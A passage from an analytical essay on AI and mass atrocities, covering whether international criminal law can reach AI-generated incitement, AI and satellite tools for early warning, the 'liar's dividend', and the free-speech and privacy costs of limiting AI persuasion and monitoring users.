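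Anand points out in *Of Code and Consequence* that the International Criminal Court can try only natural persons. When governments negotiated the court's founding treaty in 1998, France led a proposal to include companies. The proposal failed, partly because many countries' own laws didn't hold companies criminally liable. The court therefore can't try a model or the company that built it, though it could try an executive whose own conduct and intent met the legal requirements.

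The reasoning used to convict Nahimana would be difficult to apply to such an executive. Nahimana was responsible for subordinates who committed a crime, but a model is not a person and can't commit one. If its developer expected it to write advertisements and its user asked for something harmless, perhaps nobody intended genocide. Anand considers the degree of human control one of the most important factors in deciding guilt, and proposes amending the court's treaty to deal with AI.

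Incitement by a chatbot could also fail the requirement that incitement be public. The Rwanda tribunal's appeal judges overturned incitement convictions against the official Callixte Kalimanzira in 2010, partly because he had spoken to people at roadblocks and not to the general public. A chatbot might hold a million conversations, each with one person. Prosecutors could argue that a system open to everyone is public, but no international court has settled the point. If that argument failed, they would have to rely on ordinary instigation, which normally requires that someone commit or attempt the crime. The law would then be weakest before the killing starts, when stopping the chatbot would do the most good.

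### AI as a tool of prevention

Just Security's *When AI Fuels Atrocities* suggests using generative AI to search news, social media and satellite images for warning signs, particularly in places that few analysts watch. The Sudikoff Interdisciplinary Seminar on Genocide Prevention's *Generative AI, Mass Atrocities, and Atrocity Prevention* (2025) also suggests using it for public education and to help with humanitarian work. These are mostly proposals, but a few older tools have measured results.

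Mueller and Rauh (2022), in *The Hard Problem of Prediction for Conflict Prevention*, used software to sort more than four million newspaper articles by topic and predict armed conflict from changes in the topics covered. The articles helped most in countries without recent fighting, where past violence can't serve as a warning. Mass killing is much rarer than armed conflict, so the method would have fewer past cases to draw on if it were used to predict massacres.

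In Syria, a system called Sentry used sightings, sensors and software to predict where military aircraft were heading, then warned people by phone and siren. Its maker, Hala Systems, estimated that it reduced casualties by 20 to 30 per cent in heavily bombed areas. A few minutes' warning was useful because people could take shelter without waiting for a government to act.

Warnings may achieve little when people can't protect themselves, as El Fasher shows. Researchers at Yale University followed the siege by satellite and repeatedly warned of a massacre before the RSF took the city in October 2025. Their images later showed signs of mass killing. A faster system for reading satellite images would have made little difference, because outsiders already knew the danger and did not stop the RSF.

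AI can also make true warnings easier to deny. Just Security describes the "liar's dividend", the advantage people gain when they can dismiss real evidence as fake. People trying to escape responsibility have already told courts that real evidence of serious abuses was AI-generated. Standards for recording where an image came from could help, as long as they do not expose the person who took it.

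### Free speech and privacy

Governments can use laws against incitement to silence their critics. Rwanda's 2008 law against "genocide ideology" was very broadly worded. In *Safer to Stay Silent* (2010), Amnesty International reported that the authorities had used such laws against opposition politicians, journalists and others. The government had good reason to fear a return of ethnic propaganda, but a law that lets officials decide which criticism is dangerous also protects those officials from criticism. The narrower rule from the media trial leaves much vile speech unpunished, but it also makes it harder to jail a journalist for reporting abuses by the army.

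Limits on AI persuasion involve a similar choice. A company could train its models never to try to change anyone's mind about a conflict, but they could not then urge a fighter to go home or argue with someone who believes a rumour that incites killing. A rule against arguing for killing is much narrower and would barely affect legitimate users.

Monitoring is harder to limit, because a company has to scan everyone's conversations to find the few users who are planning violence. Historians, survivors and novelists also write about massacres. People may stop asking sensitive questions if they expect a company to report them, and under a violent government such a report could put the user in danger. Companies can reduce this risk by keeping records for a short time and having people review serious alarms, though neither protects users if a government can demand the records.

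The Global Centre for the Responsibility to Protect's *Evolving Technologies and Atrocity Prevention* (2026) warns that governments have used digital technologies to watch populations and target human rights defenders. Early-warning systems could add to this danger if they record which group people belong to and where they live. Rwandan officials had that information in 1994, and it helped the killers find their victims. District-level figures without names would usually be enough to direct diplomats or an aid convoy, but would be far less useful to killers going from house to house.
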